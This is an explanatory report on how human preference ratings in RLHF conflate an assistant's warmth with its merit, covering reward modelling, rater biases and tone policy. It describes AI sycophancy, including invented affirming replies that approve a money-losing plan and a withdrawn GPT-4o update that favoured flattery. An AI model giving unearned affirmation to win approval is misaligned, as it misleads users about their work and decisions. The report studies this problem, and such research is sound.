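# Separating an AI assistant's warmth from its merit in human preference ratings

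## What preference ratings record, and how warmth enters them

AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude start as language models, programs that learn to predict text from a very large body of writing. At that stage, a model can continue a passage but doesn't reliably answer questions in a way people find useful. Developers therefore train it further, partly using people's judgments of its answers, in a stage called post-training. A person either scores one answer or picks the better of two. This preference rating is a single mark for the whole answer. An answer can earn a high mark by being right, useful, or kind to the reader, and the mark alone doesn't show which.

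### From a rating to a trained assistant

The usual method for training an assistant on preference ratings is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the version OpenAI used for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. First, 40 contractors wrote example answers, and OpenAI trained the language model to imitate them, using about 13,000 prompts. For another set of 33,000 prompts, the contractors ranked several of the model's outputs from best to worst. The researchers used these rankings to train a second model, called a reward model, to predict how well the contractors would like an answer and express that as a single number. In the last step, the assistant answered 31,000 prompts that had no human labels. The reward model scored the answers, and the training algorithm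 made high-scoring ones more likely, so the contractors' tastes shaped answers that none of them had read. Ouyang and colleagues note that the procedure fits a model to the stated preferences of a specific group, mostly their labelers and researchers, and not to human values in general.

What those tastes cover depends partly on how raters interpret the question. For *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Bai, Jones and colleagues at Anthropic showed crowdworkers two replies at each turn of a conversation and told them to choose the "more helpful and honest" one. They mostly let the workers decide what such words meant, so a worker who considered kindness part of helpfulness could favor the kinder reply.

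Collecting preference ratings has since become an industry. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes developers buying ratings from specialist vendors in weekly batches, with smaller contracts costing about $500,000. Raters often mark their preference on a scale from "A is much better" to "B is much better", sometimes with a tie option in the middle. Developers commonly reduce these marks to a win or loss before fitting the reward model, which discards the strength of each preference. Ordinary users also supply ratings when an application shows them two answers side by side or offers a thumbs-up button. Lambert points out that a winning answer need not be good, since it only has to beat the alternative on the screen.

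Human ratings are no longer the only source of reward. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) sets RLHF beside two other methods: rewards that a program can check, such as whether a mathematical answer matches the known solution, and rubrics, which are lists of criteria that another language model applies. Programs mostly can't check open-ended helpfulness, and according to *What Broke & Why* (2026), learned reward models are still worth using there. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI's account of a GPT-4o update it withdrew in April of that year, lists what the company's reward signals try to capture, including whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like them. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open training recipe, uses an off-the-shelf reward model for its final stage instead of collecting new votes, so it also takes on any leaning towards warm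 answers in that model.

A vote shows only which answer won, whereas training needs a number for each answer. The bridge between them is a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives every answer a score *s* and makes the probability that answer A beats answer B the logistic function of the difference in their scores:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \sigma(s_A - s_B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(s_A - s_B)}}$$

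Equal scores give each answer a 50% chance of being preferred. A lead of 1 gives the higher-scoring answer a 73% chance, and a lead of 2 gives it 88%. Researchers fit a reward model by adjusting it until its score differences make the observed votes as probable as possible. Formally, they minimise the sum of −log σ(*s*(winner) − *s*(loser)) over all the pairs. This raises winners' scores and lowers losers' scores, most strongly where the current prediction is most wrong. The sum depends only on score differences. As Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025) note in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, adding the same amount to the score of every answer to a given prompt therefore doesn't change the predicted votes, so a score of 3 has no meaning by itself.

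### Regard, affirmation, liking and merit

Suppose a user plans to sell houseplants by monthly subscription. The plan is carefully prepared, with a launch date and a page of costs, but it has a fatal flaw: each box sells for £20 and costs £22 to fill and post. The user asks an assistant whether the plan is ready to launch. Here are four possible replies.

| | Candid | Affirming |
|---|---|---|
| Warm | "You've put real care into this, and I hope it goes well for you. It isn't ready yet: each box costs £22 and sells for £20, so every sale loses £2. Raise the price or cut the postage first." | "You've put real care into this, and I hope it goes well for you. The plan is sound and the price is right. It's ready to launch." |
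| Plain | "It isn't ready yet: each box costs £22 and sells for £20, so every sale loses £2. Raise the price or cut the postage first." | "The plan is sound and the price is right. It's ready to launch." |

Expressed regard means an assistant's words of liking, praise, care or admiration for the user. In the table, it is the opening sentence that the two warm replies share. Affirmation means telling users that their belief, work or action is right. Both replies in the right-hand column do this, though only one of them is warm. Merit is how good an answer's content and conduct are by a standard that doesn't depend on whether the user liked it. A reasonable standard here is whether the assistant catches the £2 loss and says what to do about it. The two candid replies meet that standard equally well, and both affirming replies fail it.

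Liking is the rater's favourable feeling towards the assistant, so unlike the others it is in the rater and not in the reply. Regard often produces liking, but one rater may like the assistant more for the directness of the plain and candid reply, while another may find the kind opening cloying. Any of the four can affect a rating.

From here on, sycophancy means pleasing the user at the expense of accuracy or candour, through unearned affirmation or praise. Both affirming replies are sycophantic, including the plain one. The warm and candid reply is not, because it praises care that the user really took and then gives the bad news. If the box had sold for £30, telling the user that the price was right would have been earned affirmation and therefore not sycophantic.

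Researchers differ on what counts as sycophancy. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) uses the word for seeking human approval "in unwanted ways", which covers both flattery and false agreement. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) measures only agreement with a false belief conveyed in the user's message, and its measure would treat the two affirming replies as the same. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) defines sycophancy as excessive agreement with the user's framing, but its sample reply answers a neutral question about the benefits of exercise by calling the question insightful. The user had stated no opinion, so most of what that sample adds is praise. A figure for "sycophancy" may therefore describe regard, affirmation or a mixture, and the only way to tell which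 is to read the test replies.

### What a tone bonus does to the votes

An example with invented numbers shows how warmth gets into a reward model. Suppose raters compare the plain and candid reply with a shortened version of the warm and candid one, which mentions the £2 loss but leaves out the advice to raise the price or cut the postage. The plain reply is more useful, by 0.5 on the Bradley-Terry scale. If raters voted on merit alone, the warm reply would win σ(−0.5), or 38%, of the votes. If the kind opening adds 0.8 to the warm reply's score, that reply leads by 0.3 and wins 57% of the votes, even though it is less useful.

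A reward model fitted to these votes will score the warm reply 0.3 higher, because that gap best predicts a 57% share. A merit deficit of 0.5 and a tone bonus of 0.8 add up to 0.3, but so do a deficit of 1.5 and a bonus of 1.8, or a merit advantage of 0.3 and no bonus. All three combinations would produce the same votes. Ten thousand more votes on the same pair would make the estimate of the gap more precise, but would not show how much of it comes from merit and how much from tone. If the warm reply had also told the user that the plan was sound, affirmation would be a third unknown in the sum.

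Raters could also compare matched pairs, in which two answers have the same content and differ only in tone, such as the full warm and candid reply and the plain and candid one. With a bonus of 0.8, the warm version would win 69% of the time, and an analyst could calculate the bonus from that share. The reward model would still include the bonus in its score, because it is trained to predict votes and adding 0.8 for a kind opening makes its predictions more accurate. In *Lecture 8* of a course on the subject, Lambert makes the general point that the single score compresses helpfulness, honesty and tone together with the rater's psychology and the interface the rater used.

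Real datasets contain few matched pairs by chance, and the qualities of an answer tend to occur together. If two features always occur together, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar explain, no analysis of the votes can separate their effects. Partial correlation can also make a reward model less accurate. They took a public dataset with scores for truthfulness and for following instructions, generated votes from a known mixture of the two, and varied how strongly the two were correlated in the training data. They then tested the fitted reward models on pairs where the correlation was reversed. Accuracy on those pairs was 64.5% when the qualities had been unrelated in training and 57.8% when their correlation had been 0.9. On new pairs that resembled the training data, accuracy barely changed (69.3% against 67.6%). Warmth was not one of the features, but the statistical problem is the same for any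 two correlated features, and a developer who tests a reward model only on votes like those in its training data would see almost no sign of it.

Training then enlarges any gap in the reward model's scores. In the idealised account that Shapira and colleagues analyse, the trained assistant multiplies each answer's original probability by *e* raised to the power β*s*, then rescales so that the probabilities sum to one. Here *s* is the answer's score, and β is how hard training pushes towards high scores relative to the penalty for drifting from the starting model. If the two replies from the example are equally likely at the start and β is 10, a lead of 0.3, which corresponds to a 57% majority among raters, gives the warm reply 95% of the output. If the scores had reflected merit alone, the same β would have cut the warm reply's share to less than 1%.

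Actual training only approximates this formula, because reward models learn from finite data and the algorithms fall short of the ideal. But Shapira and colleagues tested the direction of the effect for affirmation. They took prompts that contained a user's mistake and grouped them by whether a reward model scored agreeing replies higher on average than correcting ones. They then drew several answers to each prompt and kept the highest-scoring one. Drawing more answers made sycophancy more common on the prompts where agreement scored higher and less common on the others.

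### Three reasons why warm answers may score well

In practice, an analyst isn't given the 0.8 and finds only that warmer answers win more often in a large set of ratings. That pattern has at least three possible explanations.

Warmth may itself influence which reply a rater prefers. Liking the assistant may bias the rater's judgment of accuracy or usefulness (a halo effect), or the rater may simply reward pleasant company. Shapira and colleagues suggest that a rater may favour a reply that feels supportive or face-saving even without sharing the user's belief. The best-known evidence concerns affirmation more than tone. Sharma and colleagues used a language model to describe 15,000 pairs of replies from Anthropic's data in terms of 23 features, and found that matching the user's beliefs was among the best predictors of which reply was preferred. Truthfulness also predicted preference, and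 no single feature shifted the probability by more than about 6 percentage points. If this first explanation is right and the warmth does nothing for the user, the higher rating it earns is an error, and the remedy is to remove it by changing how raters work or by correcting the scores.

Better answers may also happen to be warmer. A more capable model might write both more accurately and more graciously, so its winning answers would be warmer even if warmth earned no votes. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang acknowledge the same difficulty with length in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*. They adjusted the rankings on a public site where visitors vote between two models' answers, and cautioned that a worked explanation can make an answer both longer and better. Differences among raters and prompts can also create a link between warmth and votes. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar give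 the case of medical experts, who ask more specialised questions than other users and also prefer more technical answers. Similarly, someone who writes to an assistant about a bereavement will probably get a gentler reply than someone with a spreadsheet error, and may judge answers by different standards. In these cases warmth itself isn't earning the votes, so subtracting points for it would penalise good answers that happen to be warm. The remedy is to compare answers while holding the content, the prompt and the kind of rater fixed.

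Warmth may also make a reply more useful. A user who is told kindly that a plan loses money may read to the end and change the price, while a user who is told curtly may close the window. If merit is judged by whether the user ends up with a workable plan, the warm and candid reply then has more merit than the plain one, and a reward model is right to score it higher. The model should keep the bonus for warmth where warmth helps the user, rather than give every warm reply the same bonus. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar observe that the best amount of conciseness differs between a summary and a piece of creative writing, and the same presumably goes for warmth in a reply about a bereavement and a reply about a spreadsheet. Some technical proposals don't allow for this possibility. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) classes stylistic bias, along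 with length, among the factors that have no causal influence on the true reward, and aims for scores that don't depend on them. That is reasonable for its own example, the length of a mathematical solution, but applying it to the tone of a reply to a frightened patient would assume without evidence that warmth doesn't improve the reply.

A matched pair can distinguish the second explanation from the other two. If warmth only accompanies good answers, the warm and candid reply should split the votes evenly with the plain and candid one. A clear majority for the warm version means that tone is affecting the vote, through either liking or usefulness. Collecting more votes will not show which, but a measure from outside the rating could, such as whether users went on to fix the price. More than one explanation can also be true at once. Suppose 0.3 of the invented 0.8 comes from liking and 0.5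 from real usefulness to the reader. A developer who subtracted the whole 0.8 would then remove more merit than error.

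## Deciding when warmth should count towards the score

A developer can measure how many votes an answer gains from a kind opening, but how much that warmth should count towards the score depends on what the answer was for. "I hope it goes well for you" adds little to a review of computer code, while a similar sentence may be most of what a bereaved person wanted. Someone has to decide where warmth is part of merit before anyone adjusts a score for it, and it is safer to decide before looking at the votes. A developer who looks first may call warmth useful wherever raters liked it, which would again define merit by what raters liked.

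### Three views of tone

One view is that tone is separate from an answer's merit, so a score should ignore it. A model can add the same sympathetic sentence to a correct answer or a wrong one. If that sentence earns points, training will probably teach the model to add sympathy sooner than it teaches the harder skill of being right. A score that ignores tone also means the same thing for every kind of request. Users needn't lose anything, because a developer can offer warmth separately. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) describe a ChatGPT menu in which users adjust the assistant's warmth and use of emoji.

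Every reply has some tone, so a developer who gives no credit for warmth still ends up with an assistant that has a manner, inherited from the starting model or from whatever else the reward happens to favour. A score that ignores tone can also hardly distinguish good replies from bad ones for some messages, such as "my dad died this morning", where there is no fact to check and no plan to correct.

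Others hold that warmth is part of good conduct wherever people need support. A doctor who reads out a correct diagnosis and leaves the room has done only part of the job, since the patient may be too upset to take in the treatment or may not come back. Research on therapy offers some support. *Invisible Impact of Empathy on Behavioral Change* (Li, Liang and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work that found a moderately strong correlation between therapists' empathy and their clients' outcomes, although clients who are improving may also be easier to empathise with.

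But caring conduct is different from warm words. The doctor also shows care by checking for drug interactions and explaining what happens next, and an assistant can do the same in plain language. It can also use warm words without doing any of this. A rule that rewarded warm words whenever someone needed support would reward them even when the response gave no support. The rule also depends on warmth being helpful, which may be true for only some requests.

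The remaining view is that users differ and each should get the tone they prefer. Suppose a kind opening raises a response's Bradley-Terry score by 0.8 for half the raters and lowers it by 0.8 for the other half, who find it cloying. On matched pairs, the first half choose the warm version 69% of the time and the second half 31%, which averages 50%. A reward model fitted to the pooled votes would give tone no weight, even though every rater cares about it. Tastes do vary. When Li and colleagues asked 106 people whether they would want an exercise coach to be more direct or more empathetic, the answers ranged widely and leaned towards direct.

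However, a user who asks for a gentle tone hasn't asked to hear that a bad plan is sound, and an assistant trained to satisfy each user may not distinguish between the two. Tastes also change with circumstances. One person who tried the coach enjoyed its empathetic version when stress was low, but found its reflective questions overwhelming when stress was high. The tone people prefer also may not be the one that helps them most.

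### What OpenAI asks of its assistant

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), its public description of how its models should behave, draws on all three views. The October 2025 version gives every instruction a level of authority. Guidelines have the least authority, and implicit cues from the context can override them. Only an explicit instruction can override a user-level default, and nobody can override a root-level rule in conversation. According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), tone and style are guidelines, while truthfulness and objectivity are user-level defaults. A user who writes informally may therefore get a chattier reply without asking for one, but a user who sounds hopeful about a business plan should get the same verdict as anyone else.

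The default tone has become harder to define. In early 2025 OpenAI described it as "warm, empathetic, and helpful". By March 2026 OpenAI wrote of "context-appropriate warmth and professionalism", which doesn't specify what each context calls for.

OpenAI wants an assistant that critiques someone's work to be a "firm sounding board" and not "a sponge that doles out praise". In one worked example, a user asks for an opinion of a haiku about eating fast food in a hotel room. The approved reply and the rejected reply both praise its vivid detail. The approved one also suggests adding a sensory image and mentions that the poem departs from the traditional syllable pattern. OpenAI faults the rejected one for not mentioning the pattern. Both replies are warm, so warmth doesn't explain why one was rejected.

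In another example, a user says that the Earth is flat. Both replies give the scientific view, but OpenAI rejects the one that calls the claim a misconception and apologises for being unable to endorse it. The approved reply mentions the consensus and asks why the user brought it up. If a reply can have its facts right and still fail because of its manner, tone must be part of its merit. Yet the approved reply is civil without offering praise or affection, so a developer could penalise lecturing without giving points for either of those.

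OpenAI also sets limits on warmth that users can't lift. The October 2025 revision added a root-level section on users' ties to the wider world. According to OpenAI's summary, this section discourages language that could contribute to isolation or to emotional reliance on the assistant. Under the same revision, the assistant should acknowledge the feelings of users who show signs of delusion or mania without reinforcing inaccurate or harmful ideas, which in this report's terms is regard without affirmation. An August 2026 revision clarified how to handle false premises and what kinds of relational interaction are appropriate with teenagers.

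A model may not follow a norm that its developer has published. *Model Spec* already discouraged sycophancy when OpenAI released the GPT-4o update that it withdrew in April 2025. *SpecEval* (2025), which examines how well models keep to their developers' specifications, cites that update as an example of a model departing from its specification. OpenAI partly blamed an added reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. A developer's policy on warmth therefore has to apply to the scores used in training as well as to the published document.

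### Does a warm coach get people walking?

Li and colleagues tested whether warmth helps by building three versions of a coaching chatbot for people who wanted to be more active. All three ran on GPT-4o over WhatsApp and followed the same conversation plan. The first had instructions not to be empathetic, the second used the model's ordinary manner, and the third had an added component that detected openings such as self-criticism and selected a response modelled on how health professionals had answered similar messages. The most common response was acceptance, which included praise such as "You are a fantastic mom" and remarks that the user was making great progress. Remarks about progress tell users that they are doing well, so the empathetic version mixed regard with some affirmation.

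In a pilot, 21 people each tried one version in two sessions a few minutes apart. The second session simulated a check-in two days later, after the user had missed the exercise goal. Participants generally rated the version without empathy as more enjoyable and satisfying, and the empathetic version as easier to use. Li and colleagues treat these results as descriptive because only eight people had used the version without empathy and nine the empathetic one.

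The main study lasted six weeks. Participants talked to the coach every 48 hours and changed version each week, so anyone who finished had used each version for two weeks. After each conversation they reported their recent step count and rated from 1 to 5 how strongly they intended to follow the advice, how confident they were that they could, and how useful it was. Of the 33 people who started, 16 left before trying all three versions. Li and colleagues excluded four more, mostly for inconsistent survey responses, and analysed the remaining 13, ten of them women.

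| Average result | Without empathy | Ordinary manner | Empathetic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps per day | 4,741 | 5,217 | 4,885 |
| Intention to follow advice | 4.36 | 4.33 | 4.23 |
| Confidence in following it | 4.22 | 4.26 | 4.13 |
| Usefulness of advice | 4.06 | 3.96 | 3.87 |
| Change in steps within a week | −96 | +82 | +99 |
| Change in intention within a week | −0.25 | −0.13 | +0.15 |

None of the differences in the table is statistically significant, and the uncertainty around the weekly changes in steps is many times larger than the changes themselves. The main evidence for the empathetic version is that intention and confidence each improved by 0.011 points a day more than they did with the version without empathy (p = 0.031 and p = 0.047). Neither p-value is below the 0.0125 that a standard correction for testing four outcomes would require. Steps rose clearly over the six weeks whichever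 version people used. Several people said the regular check-ins held them to account, which may explain the rise better than tone does.

Of the 18 people who did not complete the six weeks, roughly nine had last talked to the version without empathy and three to the empathetic one. That difference is too small to rule out chance.

Many participants didn't notice that the tone had changed, and some rated the version instructed to hold back empathy as the most empathetic. But when Li and colleagues had another language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, rate the conversations for empathy, that version scored significantly lower on all three scales. The ordinary and empathetic versions did not differ significantly. Li and colleagues conclude that empathy can influence people who don't consciously register it. With 13 participants, it is about as plausible that the effect was too small to notice.

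The study gives a reason not to let ratings settle whether warmth is useful. The version without empathy had the highest average rating for usefulness, while the trend in intention favoured the empathetic one, so the two measures can favour different versions. A rating may also reflect how the user feels about the relationship. One participant was at first afraid to give the chatbot negative feedback in case it got angry. But the evidence is too weak to justify requiring warmth in exercise coaching, let alone in every setting where someone might want support.

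### Scoring answers to each user's taste

If each user is to get the tone they prefer, a reward model has to score answers using a description of that user. *EVALUESTEER* (Ghate, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested how well current models do this. Its 288 user profiles combine 18 sets of values with 16 sets of stylistic tastes. Each profile describes the user's values in about 200 statements, based on real responses to the World Values Survey, an international poll on subjects such as religion, family and authority. Four more statements describe the user's tastes: long or short answers, easy or difficult language, a confident or tentative manner, and a warm or cold tone.

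The questions came from PRISM, a collection of people's conversations with chatbots and their ratings of the answers. GPT-4o wrote pairs of answers to 24 of these questions, and the model under test had to choose the one a given user would prefer. In some pairs the answers took the same position in different styles, and in others they took different positions. Ghate and colleagues tested four general-purpose language models as judges and two purpose-built reward models.

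With no information about the user, the best-performing model chose correctly 42% of the time, below the 50% expected from guessing. With the full profile, it reached about 75%. Accuracy exceeded 99% when the profile contained only the statements relevant to the question, but Ghate and colleagues had kept only the conversations on which GPT-4.1 succeeded under that condition. The 99% therefore shows that the questions had recognisable answers, and the gap of about 25 points suggests that models have trouble finding the relevant lines in a long profile. Accuracy was about 3 points lower for warmth than for the other styles.

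The models also tended to put style ahead of values. In some pairs, one answer fitted the user's values but not their preferred style, while the other fitted the style but matched the values less closely. When the models weren't told which mattered more, they chose the answer in the preferred style more often, by about 33 percentage points on average. Ghate and colleagues checked whether this was because there were 200 statements about values and only four about style. They repeated the test with four of each, and the models still favoured style.

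Without a profile, the models generally leaned towards cold, formal answers, so a developer can't assume that an uncorrected reward model favours warmth, at least on questions about values like these.

On a question about values, the benchmark counts the answer closer to the user's own view as correct. That seems reasonable for how important family should be, but the survey also includes statements such as "Immigrants increase crime rates", which evidence can support or undermine. A reward model that favoured whichever answer matched the user's belief about crime would be rewarding affirmation, so a model with a perfect score would be more sycophantic. Ghate and colleagues warn that the same techniques could push users towards ideological positions, and that collecting such detailed profiles would require users' consent.

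The results suggest that developers who only want to personalise tone could ask users how warm they want the assistant to be and give the reward model that preference without the rest of the profile. The model then doesn't have to find the relevant statement among 200, and it has no record of the user's beliefs to agree with.

### Writing the policy down

A tone policy needs to state, for each kind of request, whether warmth is required, optional or out of place. Matched pairs, which compare warm and plain versions of the same answer, make these labels precise. If warmth is required, the warm version should win. If it is optional, the two should tie unless the user has stated a preference. If it is out of place, the plain version should win. Once the developer has votes on such pairs, anyone can compare them with the policy's predictions.

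Each entry also needs a list of faults that no warmth can offset. Checking for these faults first is safer than giving them a large penalty, which a larger tone bonus could outweigh. In the houseplant example, a tone bonus of 0.8 outweighed a shortfall of 0.5 in usefulness. With the check, an answer that has a listed fault loses to any answer that has none, and tone counts only when comparing answers without these faults.

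Here is how the entries might look for three requests.

| Request | Warmth | Faults that no warmth can offset |
|---|---|---|
| A woman's father has died, and she blames herself for not calling a doctor sooner. | Required, in a sentence or two that respond to what she wrote | Claiming that nothing could have saved him; inventing details about him; encouraging her to turn to the assistant instead of to friends and family |
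| A programmer wants a review of a script that deletes old records before checking that the backup worked. | Optional, with general praise out of place | Approving the script; burying the problem under compliments; inventing defects in order to seem thorough |
| A man sends a blurred photo of a pill bottle and asks what the pill is for. | Optional, but required if he says he is frightened | Guessing the drug; offering reassurance without grounds; omitting urgent advice if someone may be in danger |

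The grief message shows why the policy has to separate regard from affirmation. The assistant doesn't know whether "You did everything you could" is true, even though it sounds like the kindest thing to say and many raters would probably like it. It can say that it is sorry, and that people often see warning signs in hindsight that weren't clear at the time. This acknowledges that she feels guilty without judging what she did.

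In the code review, some praise is useful information. Raters should credit "Your tests already cover an empty file" as content if it is true, because the programmer learns what to leave alone. They should give no credit for "Great work!", since the programmer learns nothing from it. They also shouldn't mark a review down for being friendly, as long as the problem with the backup comes first and is easy to find.

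The pill bottle example comes from OpenAI's specification, which approves a reply that asks for the name of the medicine and rejects one that guesses ibuprofen. OpenAI's general ranking of outcomes puts a confident wrong answer last, below no answer. Suppose the man adds that his small daughter has just swallowed some of the pills. The reply needs to tell him at once to call emergency services or a poison helpline. A short calming phrase may help him do it, but a paragraph of sympathy before the instruction would be a serious fault. The entry therefore has to depend on what the user has written as well as on the topic.

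Coldness can be a fault in medical answers too. When a user asks whether it's bad to take fentanyl twice a week, OpenAI rejects a reply in which the assistant says it cannot "in good conscience" endorse this. The approved reply expresses little warmth, but it explains the risk of overdose and suggests a healthcare provider or a support group.

Before using the policy, a developer can ask two people to apply it separately to the same hundred real requests. Where they disagree, the entry is probably too vague for raters to follow. A user's stated taste can settle the optional cases, but it shouldn't excuse any of the listed faults. Some developers may train a different tone for each domain, and they will need entries that specify each tone. Developers should also update the entries as evidence comes in. For example, warmth in exercise coaching is optional on present evidence, but it would become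 required if a larger trial found that people with a warm coach walked more.

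## Collecting ratings: who rates, what they are asked and why they answer as they do

A tone policy works only if the people who rate answers can follow it. A form with separate boxes for accuracy and friendliness relies on raters giving a correct answer full marks for accuracy even when they dislike its curt tone. Since at least 1920, when Edward Thorndike named the halo effect, psychologists have doubted that people can do this. Politeness, haste, or a wish to hear that they are right may also affect how people rate answers.

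### A warm lecturer and a cold one

Early evidence for the halo effect came mostly from correlations between ratings. These can't show that one judgment influences another, because pleasant people might really be better looking. Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *The Halo Effect*, therefore ran an experiment in which 118 psychology students watched a seven-minute video interview with a Belgian lecturer who spoke English with a strong accent. Half saw him play a likeable teacher who enjoyed class discussion. The others saw him play a cold one who allowed little discussion and set weekly quizzes because "you can't trust them to do the reading". The students then rated how much they would like him as a teacher, and how appealing or irritating they found his appearance, mannerisms and accent.

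On an eight-point scale, the warm version averaged 5.48 for liking and the cold version 3.18. Most students who saw the warm version found the lecturer's appearance and mannerisms appealing, while most who saw the cold one found them irritating. About half the warm group liked his accent, but almost nobody in the cold group did. Nisbett and Wilson showed both videos without sound to 34 other students, in case he had simply smiled more when playing the warm teacher. These students rated his appearance and mannerisms almost identically in the two versions, but without sound they couldn't judge whether his accent had changed.

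The students didn't notice the influence. When Nisbett and Wilson asked 34 of them whether liking the lecturer had affected their other ratings, most said it hadn't. Among another 56, those who had seen the cold version tended to believe that his appearance, mannerisms and accent had made them dislike him, when in fact their dislike had affected how they rated those traits. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that even a fair-minded reviewer's claim to judge independently should be suspect. Telling raters to ignore tone is therefore weak protection, and so is asking them afterwards whether they ignored it.

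An accent's appeal is a matter of taste, unlike an answer's correctness. Other experiments tested judgments closer to merit. Nisbett and Wilson describe a 1974 study by Landy and Sigall in which male students rated an essay more highly if they believed an attractive woman had written it, especially if the essay was poor. In *When You're Hot, You're Hot!*, students led to expect a warm lecturer judged him a more effective teacher than those led to expect a cold one. But raters cannot look up an essay's quality or a lecturer's effectiveness, so these results do not show whether liking also affects judgments of fact.

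### Politeness, validation and pay

People tend to evaluate someone more kindly when that person asks for the evaluation than when a third party does. Nass, Moon and Carney (1999), in *Are people polite to computers?*, tested whether people do the same with computers. Thirty people did a task with a text-based computer, then evaluated it on that computer, on an identical one or on paper. Those who answered on the computer they were evaluating gave more positive and more uniform ratings. A second study of 30 people found the same pattern with computers that spoke.

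The effect may not have lasted. Heyselaar (2023), in *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers*, repeated the text-based experiment with 132 people. A desktop computer taught them 20 facts about American culture, tested them and praised its own teaching. They then rated it on 21 adjectives, either on the same computer or on one in the next room. The average was 5.7 out of 9 in both cases. In the original 1994 experiment, which had ten people per condition, the averages were 5.6 and 4.5 respectively. Heyselaar suggests that people were polite to computers only while computers were new to them, but she allows that her participants may have assumed the two machines were connected and been polite to both.

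Chatbots are newer and talk much more like people, so *Linguistic perspective-taking in verbal communication with LLMs* predicts that social habits will carry over to them. It doesn't test whether this inflates ratings, but the developer can easily take the precaution of putting the rating form outside the conversation and asking the question in its own name, instead of having the assistant ask "How did I do?"

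Users who rate answers to their own questions may also want validation. Someone who has spent weeks on the houseplant plan has a reason to hope it is sound that a paid stranger lacks. The user may give the affirming reply a high mark out of relief. They may also sincerely believe it is accurate because it agrees with what they already thought. In that case, telling them to focus on accuracy won't change the mark.

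Paid strangers have less at stake, but they also have less time. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) paid crowdworkers £0.30 to give two answers overall scores and £0.60 to check two answers for errors. Median earnings were above £13 an hour, which implies that a typical scoring task took less than about 85 seconds and a typical error check less than three minutes. In that time, a worker checking for errors had to look for at least seven kinds in both answers and was supposed to check facts on Wikipedia or Google.

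The workers in Hosking and colleagues' study read carefully enough to rate an answer to a different question below the answer beside it more than 97% of the time. But anyone paid per pair earns more by working faster, and a reader can notice an answer's tone at a glance, while checking a fact may take minutes. Developers can weaken the incentive to rush by paying for time, or by paying a bonus for catching planted errors.

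### What people rewarded in PRISM

If raters want validation, their ratings should show it. The PRISM dataset is a good place to check, because its participants rated answers to their own messages, and more than half of the conversations concerned their values or a controversial topic. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, reanalysed the ratings that 1,396 participants gave to 29,347 answers. Up to four of 21 models answered each conversation's opening message, and the participant rated each answer from 1 to 100.

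Chen and colleagues measured 12 features of each answer's text and estimated how each went with the rating, using this model:

$$\text{rating} = \alpha_{\text{conversation}} + \sum_k \beta_k x_k + \mu_{\text{model}} + \pi_{\text{position}} + \text{error}$$

The term α is a separate baseline for every conversation, so the analysis compares only answers to the same message from the same person. This keeps participants who rate generously or ask about sad subjects from creating a false link between a feature and high ratings. The terms μ and π adjust for which model wrote the answer and where it appeared on the screen. Each *x* is the amount of one feature, and its β is the change in rating associated with a one-standard-deviation increase in that feature, holding the others constant.

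| Feature of the answer | Rating points per standard deviation |
|---|---|
| Length | +5.56 |
| Similarity to the user's message | +3.69 |
| Lists and headings | +1.93 |
| Coherence | +1.58 |
| Positive sentiment | +0.19 |
| Validation phrases | +0.09 |
| Caution phrases | +0.05 |
| Refusals and "as an AI" disclaimers | −2.14 |

The coefficient for length was about 60 times the one for validation phrases. Chen and colleagues give standard errors of 0.16 to 0.31 for the other features in the table, so if the errors for sentiment and validation are similar, neither coefficient is distinguishable from zero. This is evidence that raters don't give much higher ratings for stock phrases of praise and sympathy.

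The list of validation phrases and the sentiment score provide limited evidence about warmth in general. The list includes "great question", "I completely understand", "you are right" and "I am happy to", so it mixes regard, affirmation and ordinary politeness. It would also miss "The plan is sound and the price is right", which is pure affirmation. The sentiment score counts cheerful vocabulary, so an answer about a wedding could score highly even if it said nothing kind to the user.

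The statistical model also attributes some of the effect of warmth to other terms. A kind opening makes an answer longer, and any benefit from the extra words counts towards length. If one of the 21 models was warm in nearly every answer and participants liked it for that, μ would absorb most of the benefit. The coefficient for validation phrases mainly reflects whether a model's answers did better when they contained more of these phrases than was usual for that model.

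The answers also come from models that date from late 2023 and worked under a length limit. The median answer had 57 words, and about one in eight broke off mid-sentence, so the longer answer may often have been the complete one. Current assistants write longer answers, and raters may respond differently to their warmth.

An average weight near zero could also hide opposite tastes, so Chen and colleagues estimated how much each feature's weight varied between people. For length, the standard deviation of that weight was 0.171, measured in standard deviations of a person's own ratings. For validation phrases it was 0.000, and for positive sentiment it was 0.035, which was not statistically significant. The estimates don't suggest that strong opposing tastes were cancelling out, although a median of six conversations per person is too few to rule out modest ones. The weight on positive sentiment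 varied more between conversations (0.140). That could mean cheerful wording suits some requests and irritates people in others, which is the assumption behind a policy with separate entries for each kind of request.

### What raters say they want

Asking raters what matters to them may not reveal these weights. Before their conversations, PRISM participants rated the importance of seven qualities, including being factual, creative, safe and helpful, but not warmth. Chen and colleagues tested whether people who said a quality mattered more to them also gave more weight to a textual measure of it. For factual answers, they counted the numbers and capitalised words in the text. They found no clear average relationship. For each one-standard-deviation rise in stated importance, the rating increase associated with one standard deviation of the matching measure was 0.09 points larger, with a standard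 error of 0.08.

People who put factuality above other qualities did, however, give relatively high ratings to models that other participants had perceived as factual, and the same held on average across the seven qualities. In the same units, this link was 0.85 (standard error 0.23). Participants' stated priorities therefore reflected what they valued, but they valued an impression of factuality that a count of numbers and capital letters barely captured. Length, which the survey never mentioned, was one of the features most closely associated with that impression.

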